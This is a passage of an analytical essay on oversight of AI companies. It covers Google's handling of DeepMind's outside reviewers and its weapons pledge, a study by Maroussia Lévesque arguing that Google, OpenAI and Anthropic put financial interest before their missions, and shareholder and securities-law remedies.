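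Google has tried using outside reviewers, but it decided how long they stayed in place. From 2016 a panel of independent reviewers examined DeepMind's work in health care and published critical reports. The panel ended after DeepMind announced in 2018 that the health care work would move to Google. In 2019 Google appointed an external council on AI ethics and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

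A review council is also limited because the company can rewrite the principles the council applies. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons but dropped the pledge in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned over the issue, said Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and little knowledge of them.

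Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reported Google's response that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles. It may well do so, but the principles no longer contain the promise that would have mattered most here. If Google did promise in 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, nobody has tried to enforce that promise in court.

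Because DeepMind has no outside overseer, the public depends heavily on its employees to reveal problems. Some employees in Britain had signed contracts that included a lifetime ban on disparaging Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety, but it does not protect every warning about where AI research is heading. In the autumn of 2026 Google told staff it would not enforce the ban against people who leave. It also removed the lifetime element from new contracts but did not change existing ones.

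### Lévesque's comparison

DeepMind's history suggests that a laboratory without a legally independent overseer will eventually do what its owner wants. In a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, Maroussia Lévesque also doubts that the alternatives at OpenAI and Anthropic have worked much better.

She compares what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say about benefiting humanity with how they have behaved. Google belongs to a conventional for-profit corporation, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has changed its legal form twice. If legal form controlled conduct, the three companies should have resolved conflicts between mission and money differently, and OpenAI's conduct should have changed with its structure.

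Lévesque finds instead that all three resolve such conflicts "in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of AI, since companies must keep raising money to train and run their models regardless of their charters. She cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 as one sign of this pressure. In *Coming Soon* (2026), her summary of the study, she expects share listings to further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

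Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had reached a similar view from inside OpenAI. TIME reported that, after leaving its board, they wrote that self-regulation without external oversight would prove "unenforceable", particularly under the pressure of profit.

#### Shareholders and securities law

Lévesque's remedies are for advocates and civil society groups trying to hold companies to their word. Two of these remedies, shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on public companies, become available when a company lists on a stock exchange.

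Shareholder activists are unlikely to win votes at Anthropic or Alphabet, because Anthropic's founders control its general vote and Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes. Activists can still use a shareholder proposal to embarrass a company or make it explain itself. Anthropic's listing also made it far cheaper for shareholders to qualify to sue over the company's public benefit.

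Securities law is more promising where a company makes a specific claim. If a company stated in its prospectus that outside experts review every risk report, and they did not, investors could sue over the false statement. A vague promise is much harder to enforce. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Investors must also usually show that they lost money, so they would have little to claim if a company misled them about safety but prospered.

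Google's ownership of DeepMind shows the limits of disclosure duties and shareholder votes as remedies. Google was already a listed company when it bought DeepMind, but its disclosure duties did not bring the sale's ethics terms to light, and its shareholders had no vote on whether DeepMind should become independent.

### Testing the conclusion

Lévesque's narrower claim, that legal structure alone does not keep a company to its mission, has strong support. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it had to reinstate him under pressure from people without that authority. The claim that all three companies ultimately put money first is harder to establish from these cases.

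One difficulty is that the cases chosen, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are all leaders in a business that requires enormous sums of money. A laboratory that regularly gave up revenue for its mission would probably not be among them. The cases are also not independent, since the three companies compete for the same staff and customers and Google has invested in Anthropic. With so few companies, it is hard to separate the effect of a legal structure from the effects of competition and the founders' character.

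Outsiders also see only some of the conflicts. A boardroom fight becomes news, while a company that quietly abandons a profitable but dangerous product may leave no public trace. Companies can also hide the times they chose money. Ellen Aprill of Loyola Law School told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public.

A good counterexample would be a costly decision that the company's long-term commercial interest did not explain and that it would not have made under an ordinary corporate structure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point about cost, telling the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit becomes expensive.

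In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products. This refusal is the strongest candidate for a decision made at a financial cost. Anthropic knowingly risked valuable business, which is hard to reconcile with the view that companies always put money first. Goodwill from customers and staff may have offset some of the cost, though the company could not have counted on that.

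The refusal is much weaker evidence that structure matters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, led it, and there is no public sign that the Trust had to make him do so. OpenAI, which is also a public benefit corporation, soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Google, an ordinary corporation, also gave up military work in 2018, when it decided not to renew a contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The contract was small by Google's standards, and the company later returned to military work.

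The best evidence that legal structure matters is OpenAI's decision in 2025 to keep its charity in control. Its leaders had planned to end that control, partly to attract investment, and two attorneys general could press them to change course only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. OpenAI still completed a recapitalisation that suited its investors, so Lévesque could fairly count the outcome as a partial victory for financial interests. But no official had similar power over Google when DeepMind's leaders asked for outside control, and they did not get it.

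Other promises could provide clearer tests. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, as Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in its comparison of AI companies. Honouring that commitment would be very expensive and would count heavily against Lévesque's conclusion. It would also count heavily against that conclusion if Anthropic's trustees replaced a director to delay a profitable model and the delay held. OpenAI could provide a smaller test by publishing the reasons for the two delays its safety committee requested and an estimate of what they cost.
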